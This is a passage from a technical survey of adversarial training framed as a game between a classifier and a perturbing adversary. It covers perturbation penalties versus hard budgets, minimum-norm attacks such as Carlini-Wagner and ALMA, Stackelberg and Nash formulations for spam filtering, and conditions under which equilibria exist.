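Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a smooth example of the same failure. They minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) below a limit. For a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. If the limit is replaced by a penalty c·sin(x) added to the objective, the answer is π/2 for every c below 1 and 0 for every c above 1. The two tie at c = 1, so no value of c gives π/6. Their subject is constraints on trained models, but the example carries over if x stands for the adversary's effort, sin(x) for the size of the perturbation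 and −cos(x) for the error. When error rises slowly at first and faster later, an adversary penalised for perturbation size makes either the largest perturbation available or none.

Concavity is sufficient but not necessary for the two to agree. The squared loss of a linear model is convex in δ, but *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) proves that for a quadratic loss, the smallest upper bound over all prices equals the worst case under the budget. For any error measure, no perturbation of the same length or less causes more error than the one the priced adversary prefers. So a priced attack is always the best attack for some budget, even though many budgets have no price that leads to them.

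Over a whole dataset, a price acts most like a budget shared by all the inputs. In the example with classes A and B, a price of 2 led to an average movement of 0.040 per input. An adversary with no price but a limit of 0.040 on its average movement could do no better than make the same moves, which shift the inputs closest to the boundary. A separate budget of 0.5 for every input also produces 30.9% error, but that adversary has no reason to avoid pointless moves on the other inputs. The Wasserstein methods in several of the titles above are named after a distance that measures how far data must move to turn one dataset into another. This is why they repeatedly lead to problems with a perturbation price.

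Whether to penalize or constrain the perturbation depends on what the limit represents. Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints when a requirement is non-negotiable and accept penalties for soft preferences. A penalty suits a spammer who loses a little with every added word. The requirement that a picture still look like a dog is closer to a constraint, and an adversary that has an unbounded surrogate loss and faces only a penalty may violate it on the inputs where the classifier is weakest.

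### Looking for the smallest perturbation

The same trade-off between error and norm appeared in attacks on neural networks before anyone used it to train them. Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), wanted the shortest perturbation r that makes a network assign a chosen wrong label l. They could not solve that directly, so they minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

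and searched over c. A low loss on the wrong label is good for the attacker, so this is a priced adversary with λ = c. They note that the method would be exact for a convex loss and is only approximate for a network. They describe looking for the smallest c that works, which is probably a slip, since c multiplies the norm and the shortest perturbation comes from the largest c at which the attack still succeeds.

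Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), put the weight on the error and minimised ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), so λ = 1/c. Their L2 attack squares the norm. Their f measures how far the target label's score is below the highest score among the other labels, and it is zero once the target label scores highest. The adversary gains nothing from extra confidence, so f behaves much more like the 0-1 error than cross-entropy does. It also avoids much of the trouble with penalties described above. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties that, like f, apply only while a constraint is violated.

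On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 (λ above 10). With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran a binary search for c on every image, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 optimisation steps each. In effect, they were searching for the highest perturbation price λ at which the adversary still gains by attacking. For the 0-1 error and a plain norm, that price is 1/d, where d is the distance to the boundary, so finding one gives the other.

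The right price varies widely. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best c for many MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed a higher c, which means a lower λ. If λ is fixed at the start of training, a price that once allowed many attacks may deter most of them as the learner becomes more robust, and the learner then stops seeing the perturbations it is supposed to learn from.

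Their own attack, DDN, doesn't use a perturbation price. It sets the perturbation's length directly, shortening it slightly whenever the network misclassifies the picture and lengthening it whenever the network is right. DDN attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures in less than 10 minutes, while Carlini and Wagner's method took more than 35 hours. This made DDN fast enough for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with DDN classified 67.6% of pictures correctly under attacks of L2 norm up to 0.5, compared with 56.1% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Their network was trained against maximum-norm attacks, which probably explains part of the gap.

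Other researchers kept the price but let it change during the attack. In *PDPGD*, Matyasko and Chau (2021) treat a single attack as a game. One player adjusts the perturbation to keep it small and the penalty low, while an opponent adjusts the weight on misclassification, raising it as long as the network still classifies the image correctly. Both move at every step, so there is no outer search. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) developed the ALMA attack, which also updates the weight at every step. The raw updates made the weight spike, so the researchers smoothed it with a running average. On one MNIST digit, this cut the perturbation's final L2 norm from 2.13 to 1.71.

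Attacks of this kind are still among the strongest available. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built sets of complementary attacks from a pool of minimum-norm methods. For the L2 norm, their selection procedure relied most on PDGD, Matyasko and Chau's attack for smooth norms, along with ALMA and a minimum-norm version of projected gradient descent. With 4,000 passes through the network per image, the set matched or beat AutoAttack, the standard benchmark attack, on 12 of 13 held-out defences in a comparison covering the full range of perturbation sizes.

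Minimum-norm attacks estimate d for every image, so a single run is enough to plot accuracy against budget. Scionis and colleagues found that rankings of defences depend heavily on the budget. Under the L2 norm, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places as the budget varied. The 0-1 payoff at any price λ can also be computed from this curve, because it is the average error rate over budgets from 0 to 1/λ. A priced score is therefore less sensitive to one arbitrary budget, though it still depends on the value of 1/λ.

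### Choosing the error measure, the norm and λ

A single λ works only if error and norm stay on comparable scales throughout the attack. Carlini and Wagner showed that cross-entropy falls far short of this condition. Near a typical unaltered image, the network is so confident that the gradient of the loss was about 2⁻²⁰, while at the nearest adversarial example it was about 2⁻¹, roughly 500,000 times as large. Under a plain norm, the adversary doesn't move at all unless λ is below the size of the gradient. A λ low enough to start the attack is therefore far too low to restrain it later, and the adversary makes whatever changes reduce the loss fastest, with little regard for the length of the perturbation. Across the seven error measures they tried, the quality of the attacks differed by a factor of three, and cross-entropy did worst.

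A squared norm removes the obstacle at the start, because the first tiny step adds almost no penalty, but it does not fix the mismatch later on. Measures based on the network's raw scores work better because those scores change at a fairly steady rate between the original image and the adversarial one. But multiplying all the scores by 10 makes the error term ten times as large without changing any label. In ALMA, Rony and colleagues cancel any such factor by dividing the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall.

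The choice of norm affects where the adversary puts its changes. An L2 penalty spreads them in proportion to the gradient. Zhang and Zhu (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Design of Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines with Adversaries*, penalise an attacker who alters training data for the number of entries changed, which favours a few large edits. The maximum norm works poorly with gradient methods because it penalises only the largest change. When Carlini and Wagner tried it, the search kept reducing the change to one pixel while the change to another grew past it. They replaced it with a penalty on every change above a threshold, which they lowered step by step. ALMA also accepts measures of visible difference, such as a colour-difference formula from the display and printing industries, and these may be closer to what a designer wants to limit.

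Even for a fixed norm, λ has units, so its effect depends on the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, λ must be 255 times as large to have the same effect when the penalty is proportional to the norm, and about 65,000 times as large when it is proportional to the squared norm. Resolution matters too. Doubling an image's width and height doubles the L2 norm of the same visible pattern, because the pattern covers four times as many pixels. A value of λ from another paper is therefore close to meaningless without the pixel scale, the resolution and the error measure.

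With the 0-1 error, a sensible starting value for λ is 1 divided by the length of the longest perturbation worth defending against. There is no such conversion for a surrogate loss, so λ is usually set by trial and error. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, tuning a penalty on the number of active weights in a network took seven full training runs to hit a target of 50%. They prefer to state the target and let the coefficient adapt. For the adversary, this would mean raising λ when the average perturbation is longer than intended and lowering it when it is shorter. The designer then chooses a length, which is easier to justify than a value of λ, and λ adjusts as the learner's weights change.

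## Does it matter who bears the cost and who moves first?

In a game, the learner and the adversary respond to each other, so the outcome can depend on whether the learner gains when the adversary is penalized for a perturbation, and on which player commits first. A game in which each player has two moves to choose from is enough to show both effects.

### A game with two moves each

Each input is a single number. Attackable inputs are 60% of the data and have the value 1, and the learner should flag them. The other 40% are benign, have the value 0.6, and should pass. The learner chooses a high threshold of 0.8 or a low threshold of 0.5 and flags everything above it. The adversary can leave the attackable inputs alone or move them all to 0.6, which makes them indistinguishable from benign ones. The perturbation penalty is λ = 1 per unit of distance, so moving 60% of the inputs by 0.4 gives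 a total penalty of 0.24.

With the high threshold, the learner makes no errors if the adversary stays and misses every attackable input if it moves. With the low threshold, the learner flags everything and gets the benign 40% wrong either way. The adversary's payoff, error minus penalty, is:

| | Adversary stays | Adversary moves |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 0 | 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 |
| Low threshold | 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16 |

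No pair of moves is stable. The adversary gains by moving when the learner uses the high threshold. The learner then prefers the low threshold, which cuts the error from 0.60 to 0.40. Moving now achieves nothing, so the adversary stays put to avoid the penalty, and the learner goes back to the high threshold. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find a similar cycle in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, where a defender has one sensor for two routes. The attacker takes the uncovered route, the defender moves the sensor there, and the attacker switches.

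In the only equilibrium, both players randomise. If the learner plays the high threshold with probability p, staying gives the adversary 0.40(1 − p) and moving gives 0.36p + 0.16(1 − p). Both equal 0.24 at p = 0.4. If the adversary stays with probability q, error minus penalty is 0.36(1 − q) under the high threshold and 0.40q + 0.16(1 − q) under the low one. Both equal 0.24 at q = 1/3. In equilibrium, the learner therefore plays the high threshold 40% of the time, the adversary stays a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0.24. The error rate is 0.40, which is the value of the game plus the adversary's average penalty of 0.16.

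Without a penalty, the cycle disappears because the low threshold and moving form a pure equilibrium. The adversary gets 0.40 against the low threshold whether it moves or stays, so it has no reason to stop moving, and the low threshold is the learner's best response to moved inputs.

### Crediting the learner with the penalty

In the zero-sum version of the game, the learner's payoff is the penalty minus the error, so the learner gains 0.24 whenever the adversary moves. This gain is odd, because an email provider doesn't benefit from the time a spammer spends rewording messages.

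The credit does not change the Nash equilibria, because it leaves the learner's best responses the same. The penalty depends only on what the adversary does, so it cancels when the learner compares two classifiers against the same perturbations.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio apply this argument to false alarms. Their defender faces an attacker with probability p and a normal user otherwise. An attack v earns the attacker a reward R(v), minus c_d if the defender detects it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus c_fa for each false alarm. The attacker gets nothing from false alarms, so the game is general-sum. But the false-alarm loss depends only on the classifier, so adding it to the attacker's payoff doesn't change the attacker's choices. This gives a zero-sum game with the same equilibria, which linear programming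 can solve.

Their attacker's payoff also fits the penalised form. Dividing it by c_d and dropping constants leaves the chance of evading detection minus 1/c_d times the reward the attacker gives up by choosing a milder attack. The penalty weight is therefore λ = 1/c_d, and it multiplies forgone reward instead of an L2 norm.

In equilibrium, the defender can randomise over thresholds on R(v) without losing anything by ignoring other classifiers. Where the attacker mixes between reward levels, the chance of detection rises from one level to the next by the difference in reward divided by c_d, just enough to cancel the benefit of being greedier. The attacker imitates normal users. If detection of v is possible but not certain, the attacker chooses v with probability

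((1 − p)/p) × (c_fa/c_d) × (the share of normal users who produce v)

The two-threshold game is a special case of this game, with p = 0.6, c_d = c_fa = 1 and R(v) = v. R increases by 0.4 between 0.6 and 1, so the learner chooses the high threshold with probability 0.4. All benign inputs are at 0.6, so the adversary moves to 0.6 with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.

Dritsoula and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps its reward even when caught. They say this assumption fits fake news or malicious apps, which do some harm before anyone removes them, but not spam that a filter blocks before the user sees it.

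Crediting the learner with the penalty matters when the learner must commit first, because its choice of threshold then affects whether the adversary moves. The adversary moves if the threshold is high and stays if it is low. A learner credited with the penalty compares 0.36 for the high threshold with 0.40 for the low one, so it picks the high threshold and ends up with an error of 0.60. A learner that counts only error compares 0.60 with 0.40, so it picks the low threshold and ends up with an error of 0.40.

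The one good reason to subtract the penalty anyway is that, as the previous section explained, λε plus the adversary's best payoff is a ceiling on the error that an adversary with budget ε can cause. If the adversary can move inputs by 0.24 on average, the ceiling at λ = 1 is 0.60 for the high threshold and 0.64 for the low one. The first ceiling is exact, but the low threshold's true worst case is only 0.40, so a learner that keeps λ at 1 still wrongly picks the high threshold. Lowering λ to 0 reduces the low threshold's ceiling to 0.40, while the high threshold's stays at 0.60. A learner that adjusts λ along with the classifier therefore correctly picks the low threshold.

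When standard adversarial training includes a penalty on perturbation size, it credits the learner for the adversary's penalty, even if this is unintended. The learner holds the perturbation fixed while it updates the weights, so the update is the same with or without the credit. By Danskin's theorem, however, this update lowers the adversary's best payoff, which is error minus penalty. To lower error alone, a learner that moves first must also account for how the next perturbation will change with the weights.

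For the linear classifier from the previous section, with a squared penalty on perturbation size and where the hinge loss is active, the adversary raises the loss by ‖w‖²/(2λ) and incurs a penalty of ‖w‖²/(4λ). A learner credited with this penalty therefore faces an extra ‖w‖²/(4λ), while a leader that counts only its loss faces ‖w‖²/(2λ), which is twice as much weight decay.

### Committing to a mix

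A learner that moves first can do better still by committing to a probability for each threshold, provided that the adversary sees the probabilities but not which threshold is drawn. If the learner plays the high threshold with probability 0.39, the adversary gets 0.244 from staying and 0.238 from moving, so it stays and the error is 0.244. The error is 0.40 both in the Nash equilibrium and when the learner commits to the low threshold.

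At exactly 0.4, the adversary is indifferent between staying and moving. The error is 0.24 if it stays and 0.48 if it moves, so the learner can get arbitrarily close to 0.24 but cannot count on reaching it. Lin and colleagues give an example of the same problem in their intrusion game, where the defender can approach a best payoff but has no strategy that attains it if ties go against the defender.

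Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains why committing first can benefit the leader only in a general-sum game. In a zero-sum game, committing to the best mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts, by the minimax theorem. In a general-sum game, it can help, and it never hurts if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. In one of Conitzer's examples, the leader gets 1 when both players move at once, 2 by committing to a single move, and up to 2.5 by committing to a mixed strategy.

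In the threshold game, the learner's probability of playing high is about 0.4 whether or not the adversary sees it in advance. This is useful because a defender often doesn't know how much an attacker has observed. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) identifies a class of games in which the defender's best commitment is always a Nash strategy too. The result can fail when an attacker can attack several targets at once.

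### A learner that leads against a squared price

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, studied a learner that leads against a squared L2 penalty, with spam filtering as the application. The learner commits to weights w and flags an email x if its score w·x is positive. The senders see w and then alter each email to minimise

ℓ(w·(x + δ)) + (ρ/2)‖δ‖²

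where ℓ is the senders' own loss. In this report's notation, the price on the squared norm is λ = ρ/2. The learner minimises its classification loss on the altered emails plus ordinary weight decay, and gets no credit for the senders' penalty. In two of the three versions, ℓ rises with the score regardless of whether the email is spam, because every sender wants their mail delivered. The third is a worst-case version in which the senders' loss is the negative of the learner's.

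Finding the learner's best commitment means solving one optimisation problem with another inside it. Even when everything is linear, such problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. Brückner and Scheffer's main theorem removes the inner problem if ℓ is convex and smooth and the senders can move an email's features freely. Each email then has a single best alteration, x + τw, so it moves along the weight vector by an amount that solves

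τ = −ℓ′(w·x + τ‖w‖²)/ρ

This leaves one optimization problem over w and a τ for each email. The problem is generally not convex, so standard solvers may find only a local optimum. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) presents an algorithm meant to find the global optimum in the special case of squared losses.

If ℓ is linear, then τ = −1/ρ and every email moves by ‖w‖/(2λ), the same distance as with an active hinge loss in the previous section. The theorem does not cover the worst-case version, because the learner's loss and its negative cannot both be convex unless they are linear.

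Brückner and Scheffer tested the filters on four email collections, three of them spanning several years. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest emails and tested it on later ones, split into 20 periods per collection. The table shows how often the Stackelberg filter with a logistic loss was significantly better or worse than each alternative in these 80 comparisons:

| Alternative | Stackelberg filter better | Stackelberg filter worse |
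|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Support vector machine built to resist feature changes | 30 | 18 |
| Nash filter, with both players moving at once | 16 | 14 |
| Stackelberg filter with worst-case loss | 48 | 9 |
| Stackelberg filter with linear loss | 23 | 10 |

The close result against the Nash filter suggests that the order of moves mattered little here, and modelling what senders want seems to have mattered more. The worst-case version beat plain logistic regression in 29 comparisons and never lost to it, but it lost to the Nash filter in 57 and won only 2. It also needed a different optimisation method, which may explain some of that gap.

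The spammers in the data were not responding to these particular filters, so the test only measures how well each filter coped with changes in email over time. Most methods did about equally well on the one collection that covered only about three months. The advantage of the game-based filters also shrank as the number of training emails grew.

As expected, the model predicted that senders would change fewer words when the penalty for changes, ρ, was higher. At ρ = 4, it predicted about 32 changed words in each spam message and 3 in each legitimate one. At ρ = 1,024, it predicted 1.7 changed words per spam message and almost none in legitimate mail.

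### Can the adversary lead?

Brückner and Scheffer object to earlier models in which the adversary moves first, including one by Liu and Chawla. In these models, the adversary reveals how it will change the data before the learner chooses a classifier, so the learner only has to train on the changed data. Brückner and Scheffer consider this contrary to the whole idea of an adversarial problem. The objection applies equally to Chivukula and Liu's later game.

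Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of play depends on how fast each side adapts. Suppose a provider retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers revise their messages once a week. For most of the week, each new message faces a filter that has already adjusted to it, so the spammer effectively leads and should choose the message with that adjustment in mind. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness conditions, play approaches the corresponding Stackelberg equilibrium if the speeds differ enough and both sides learn well.

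Both sides can even prefer this order. In one of their examples, the learner fits a linear regression and people shift their features by up to a distance B to raise their predicted scores. With B = 2 and true coefficients of length 1, if the learner leads, the manipulation adds 0.40 to its loss and raises people's scores by 0.40. If the people lead, the manipulation adds only 0.25 to the learner's loss and raises their scores by 0.50. People who lead limit their shift to 1, because a larger one would make the learner rely less on the features they manipulate. Simulations with a squared-norm penalty showed a similar pattern, and the difference between the two orders shrank as the penalty increased.

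In the threshold game, by contrast, an adversary that must commit first to a single action chooses to move, the learner replies with the low threshold, and the adversary gets 0.16. If the learner commits to the low threshold first, the adversary gets 0.40. The learner's error is 0.40 in both cases, so it gains nothing by letting the adversary go first. It would do better by committing to a mix of thresholds.

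If the slower player counts as the leader, the learner leads in Mądry and colleagues' training loop, where the adversary takes seven steps for each weight update. In Chivukula and Liu's genetic search, the learner retrains fully between rounds, so the adversary is the slower player. That gives some support to their calling it the leader, but a leader should also anticipate the follower's response, and their adversary doesn't anticipate the retraining.

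Describing training as a Stackelberg game may not change much in practice. In *Adversarial Training for Machine Learning Classifiers Against Multiple Adversaries*, Quadri (2025) uses this framing on CIFAR-10 and reports 66.18% robustness after one pass through the data, compared with 64.72% for standard adversarial training. Quadri's method also gives more weight to vulnerable images and uses reinforcement learning to tune the training settings, so the order of moves may have contributed nothing to this small gain.

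### Adversaries that want particular errors

A penalty on perturbation size gives the adversary a reason to limit how far it moves an input. In *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024), the adversary is instead selective about which errors it causes. An online seller, for example, may want a classifier to mistake a product for a more expensive one, but not for a cheaper one. Perturbation size is capped but not penalized. The adversary's utility is 1 if an image with correct label y receives a label that the adversary wants for y, and 0 otherwise.

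This departure from the zero-sum game can change the Nash equilibria. Unlike the perturbation penalty, the difference between the two players' payoffs does not cancel here, because the wrong label an image receives depends on both the classifier and the perturbation.

The learner trains against a set of utilities that it considers plausible and prepares for the worst one in the set. If the set contains every possible utility, this is ordinary adversarial training. Ehrenberg and colleagues tried two narrower sets. In one, the adversary wants errors within a category, such as a dog labelled as a cat. In the other, it wants errors across categories, such as a dog labelled as a truck. For a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

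| Training | Unaltered images | Within-category attacks | Across-category attacks | Attacks seeking any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 79.8% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| Against within-category attacks | 78.9% | 52.5% | – | 40.7% |
| Against across-category attacks | 85.1% | – | 73.4% | 33.4% |

Knowing the adversary's aims helped most when those aims were hard to achieve. Training only against attacks that aim for across-category errors raised accuracy by 6 points under those attacks and by 5.3 points on unaltered images, but lowered it by 12.1 points against an adversary that would accept any error.

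The gains were larger on GTSRB, a collection of German road signs. Training against within-category attacks raised accuracy under those attacks from 55.4% to 64.9%. It also raised accuracy under attacks aimed at causing any error, from 53.9% to 61.7%, even though ordinary adversarial training is designed for those attacks. So some of the improvement probably comes from a better training procedure rather than from knowing what the adversary wants.

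### The case for assuming the worst

Modelling the adversary's interests helps only if the model is roughly right. In the threshold game, a learner that uses the high threshold with probability 0.39 expects an error of 0.244, assuming λ is 1. If λ is actually 0.9, the adversary prefers to move, and the error almost doubles to 0.478. A learner that always uses the low threshold has an error of 0.40 whatever the value of λ. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg model assumes that the defender knows the adversary's costs and possible moves perfectly, which few defenders do.

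A zero-sum model also gives a guarantee against adversaries that don't behave rationally. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that their defender's equilibrium strategy limits its losses whatever the attacker does, even if the attacker is a badly tuned script. But the guarantee applies to the zero-sum game's payoff, which can include more than error. In the threshold game, playing the high threshold with probability 0.4 keeps error minus penalty at or below 0.24, while error alone can reach 0.48. To guarantee a limit on error alone, the learner has to leave the penalty out of its own payoff, and the best limit it can then guarantee is 0.40, by playing the low threshold.

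This caution can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. In Ehrenberg and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet18 classified 93.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training, but only 79.8% after adversarial training. That is a lot of accuracy to give up if serious attacks are rare, or if attackers want only a few kinds of error.

A learner with partial knowledge can choose an intermediate strategy. In the threshold game, the adversary stays as long as the learner's probability of playing high is below 0.4λ. If the learner knows only that λ is at least 0.5, it can play high with probability just under 0.2, which gives an error of about 0.32. If λ is actually below 0.5, the error rises to no more than 0.44.

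## Does the game have an equilibrium?

The game with two thresholds has a mixed equilibrium because, by Nash's theorem, every game with finitely many moves has one. In adversarial training, both players have infinitely many moves, and such games may have no equilibrium. Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the error measure, which classifiers the learner can use, whether the players can randomise, and whether the adversary's payoff includes a penalty for perturbation size.

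### How a small price rules out a pure equilibrium

Pinot and colleagues studied a zero-sum game with two classes and the 0-1 error. The learner picks a classifier h, the sign of a continuous function, and inputs of either class can occur anywhere. The adversary picks a rule φ that moves each input by at most ε, depending on its position and class. The adversary's payoff is

R(h, φ) − λΩ(φ)

where R is the error rate on the moved inputs and Ω is one of two penalties. The norm penalty is the average L2 distance moved. The mass penalty is the share of inputs that the adversary moves at all, however far, and represents a limit on how many times it can query the classifier.

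Without the penalty, the earlier example with two normal distributions (As centred on 1, Bs on −1, threshold at 0) has a pure equilibrium. An adversary with a budget of 0.5 can shift every A left by 0.5 and every B right by 0.5. The best threshold against the shifted inputs is still 0, and no attack within the budget causes more errors at that threshold. The error rate at this equilibrium is 30.9%.

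Pinot and colleagues call this kind of equilibrium trivial because most of the moves don't change how a point is classified. An A that starts above 0.5 stays on the correct side, and one that starts below 0 was already misclassified.

The equilibrium nevertheless requires the wasted moves. Suppose the adversary moves only the As between 0 and 0.5 and the Bs between −0.5 and 0, each to just across the threshold. The error rate is again 30.9%, but the attack has sorted the inputs near the threshold by class, leaving only Bs between 0 and 0.5 and only As between −0.5 and 0. If the learner relabels those two intervals to match, its error against this attack falls to 6.7%, less than half of the 15.9% it makes with no adversary.

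The old attack now helps the learner, because it moves As from a stretch labelled B into one labelled A. The adversary does much better with a new attack. Every A below 1 is either already misclassified or within 0.5 of a stretch labelled B, and the same holds in mirror image for the Bs, so the error rate rises to 50%.

At a price of zero, the adversary is indifferent to wasted moves and can make them. At any positive price it strictly prefers to skip them, and the trivial equilibrium disappears. The general proof has the same steps:

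1. Take any classifier and the adversary's best response to it. The adversary moves an input only if the classifier gets it right and the boundary is within reach. Under the norm penalty it moves the input exactly to the boundary, which counts as an error. Under the mass penalty it can move the input anywhere across.
2. A strip on the positive side of the boundary has therefore lost all its positive inputs. The negative inputs in the strip were misclassified from the start, so the adversary left them there.
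3. A learner playing a best response gives every region the label that is more common there. In the strip that label is negative, but the classifier labels it positive, so the classifier is not a best response to the attack.

Pinot and colleagues take λ and ε both below 1, so the penalty rules out only perturbations that cause no error. Under the norm penalty, a larger λ narrows the strip of points worth attacking to a width of 1/λ but never eliminates it. Under the mass penalty, if λ is above 1, every attack lowers the adversary's payoff, and the best ordinary classifier is then part of a pure equilibrium.

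The proof also has an exception, because it assumes the classifier has a decision boundary. Suppose 60% of inputs are As, 40% are Bs, and the two classes look exactly alike. The learner does best by labelling everything A, and the adversary cannot change any label by moving inputs. This is a pure equilibrium with a 40% error rate, whatever the penalty on perturbation size. The theorem therefore needs the further condition that each class is the more likely one for some inputs.

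### How much the missing equilibrium matters

The game has no pure equilibrium at a penalty weight of λ = 0.01 or at λ = 0.9, but at 0.01 it comes close to having one. In the example, the trivial strategy moves inputs by 0.5 on average, and the adversary's best response moves them by 0.040. At λ = 0.01, the adversary gains only 0.0046 by switching from the trivial strategy to the best response, and the learner gains nothing by switching. More generally, if a pair of strategies is an equilibrium under a hard budget ε, then after a penalty with weight λ is added, neither player can gain more than λε by deviating.

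Pinot and colleagues conclude that an attack designed without knowledge of the classifier always does strictly worse than one tailored to it. Their theorem does not quite prove this, because a game can also lack an equilibrium when a player can approach its best payoff without ever reaching it. If the game without a penalty on perturbation size has an equilibrium, the untailored attack's disadvantage is again at most λε.

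They also conclude that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defence, because a new optimal attack will always exist after retraining. This is a problem for anyone who, like Chivukula and Liu, stops training at what they take to be a Nash equilibrium. A learner that minimises the worst-case payoff can still have a best classifier, even though it would want to switch to another if the adversary's reply were fixed.

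### Pure equilibria under a hard budget

The trivial equilibrium is a special case of a general result. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) proved that the game with two classes, the 0-1 error and a hard budget has a pure equilibrium whenever inputs are vectors of numbers and the learner can assign either label to any region. They attribute Pinot and colleagues' opposite conclusion to the penalty.

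Their formula for the error rate at equilibrium has a simple interpretation when the classes are equally common. The adversary pairs each A with a different B. It can move both to their midpoint only if they are at most 2ε apart, and the learner must then get one of them wrong. The error rate is half the largest share of As that the adversary can pair with Bs at most 2ε away. In the example with ε = 0.5, that share is 61.7%, which gives the same 30.9% error rate as before.

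Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem, the problem of rearranging one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty for a pair is 1 if its members are more than 2ε apart and 0 otherwise.

The pairing argument also works in more general spaces if there is a point halfway between any two inputs. Emails represented by which words they contain fail this condition, because nothing lies halfway between two emails that differ in one word. Where midpoints exist, Pydi and Jog proved that neither player loses by moving first. They did not prove that an optimal classifier exists in this setting, so they guarantee only approximate equilibria, in which neither player can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by changing strategy.

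Other work extends the result to more classes and other losses. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) shows how to recover the optimal classifier and the optimal attack from a transport problem with one distribution per class. Their *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) proves that optimal classifiers exist in three versions of the game.

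For surrogate losses and two classes, Frank and Niles-Weed proved in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) that an optimal classifier and an optimal attack exist and that the order of moves makes no difference. They also proved a lemma that any attack optimal for the exponential loss is optimal for every other loss they consider. Under a hard budget, then, the same attack can remain optimal when the surrogate changes, even though the optimal classifier changes. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) uses their theorem to derive the corresponding result for the 0-1 error.

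All these results assume that the learner can use essentially any function as a classifier. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent the classifier that the equilibrium requires.

### Mixed equilibria with a limited set of classifiers

Limiting the learner's choice of classifiers can remove the pure equilibrium even when the payoff doesn't penalize perturbation size. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which half the inputs are at 0 and belong to class B, while the other half belong to class A and are split equally between −1 and 1. The adversary can move any input by up to 1. The learner can choose between two classifiers, one that labels only inputs below −½ as A and one that labels only inputs above ½ as A.

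The adversary can make either classifier err on every input. If the learner chooses between them by tossing a coin, the error rate falls to 75%, because the adversary has to guess whether to move the Bs to −1 or to 1. If the adversary always moved them to 1, the learner could cut the error rate to 50% by always using the classifier that labels only inputs below −½ as A. So the adversary tosses a coin too, and neither player can then do better by changing strategy alone.

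The learner has to randomise because its list of classifiers is short. If it could label everything B, its error rate would be 50% whatever the adversary did, which is lower than the mixture's. This is also the lowest error rate possible by Pydi and Jog's formula, since every A in this example is close enough to a B to be paired with one.

Real learners choose from a limited set of classifiers, such as the networks with a given architecture. Meunier and colleagues studied a game in which the learner randomizes over such a set and the adversary randomly perturbs each input within its budget. They proved that neither player loses by moving first, for any such set and any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition. An optimal attack exists, and the learner can get as close as it likes to the optimal payoff, so the game always has approximate mixed equilibria.

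An exact equilibrium exists if the list of classifiers is finite, or if the weights come from a closed and bounded set and the loss varies continuously with them. The 0-1 error does not vary continuously, because it jumps when a small change in the weights changes a predicted label. With the 0-1 error and a continuous range of weights, the theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria.

*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that an idealised, continuous-time form of training converges to a mixed equilibrium under a hard budget. It cites Pinot and colleagues for the claim that this game can lack a pure equilibrium. Their theorem is about the penalised game, but the example with two classifiers supports the claim.

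Meunier and colleagues also proved that the learner does not need to randomise if the set of weights and the loss are both convex. This result is of limited use for neural networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights. They add that, according to earlier work, no convex loss is a good stand-in for the 0-1 error when there is an adversary.

### Mixed equilibria with a price

Pinot and colleagues left open whether their penalised game has a mixed equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues' argument can mostly answer this, although they apply it only to a hard budget. The argument relies on the payoff being linear in each player's probabilities and on the adversary's possible plans forming a compact set, roughly one that is closed and bounded. Both properties still hold after subtracting λ times the average distance moved, and this penalty does not depend on the learner's choice. The penalised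 game therefore has approximate mixed equilibria, but usually no pure one.

A recent result treats the price directly. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, studied the game

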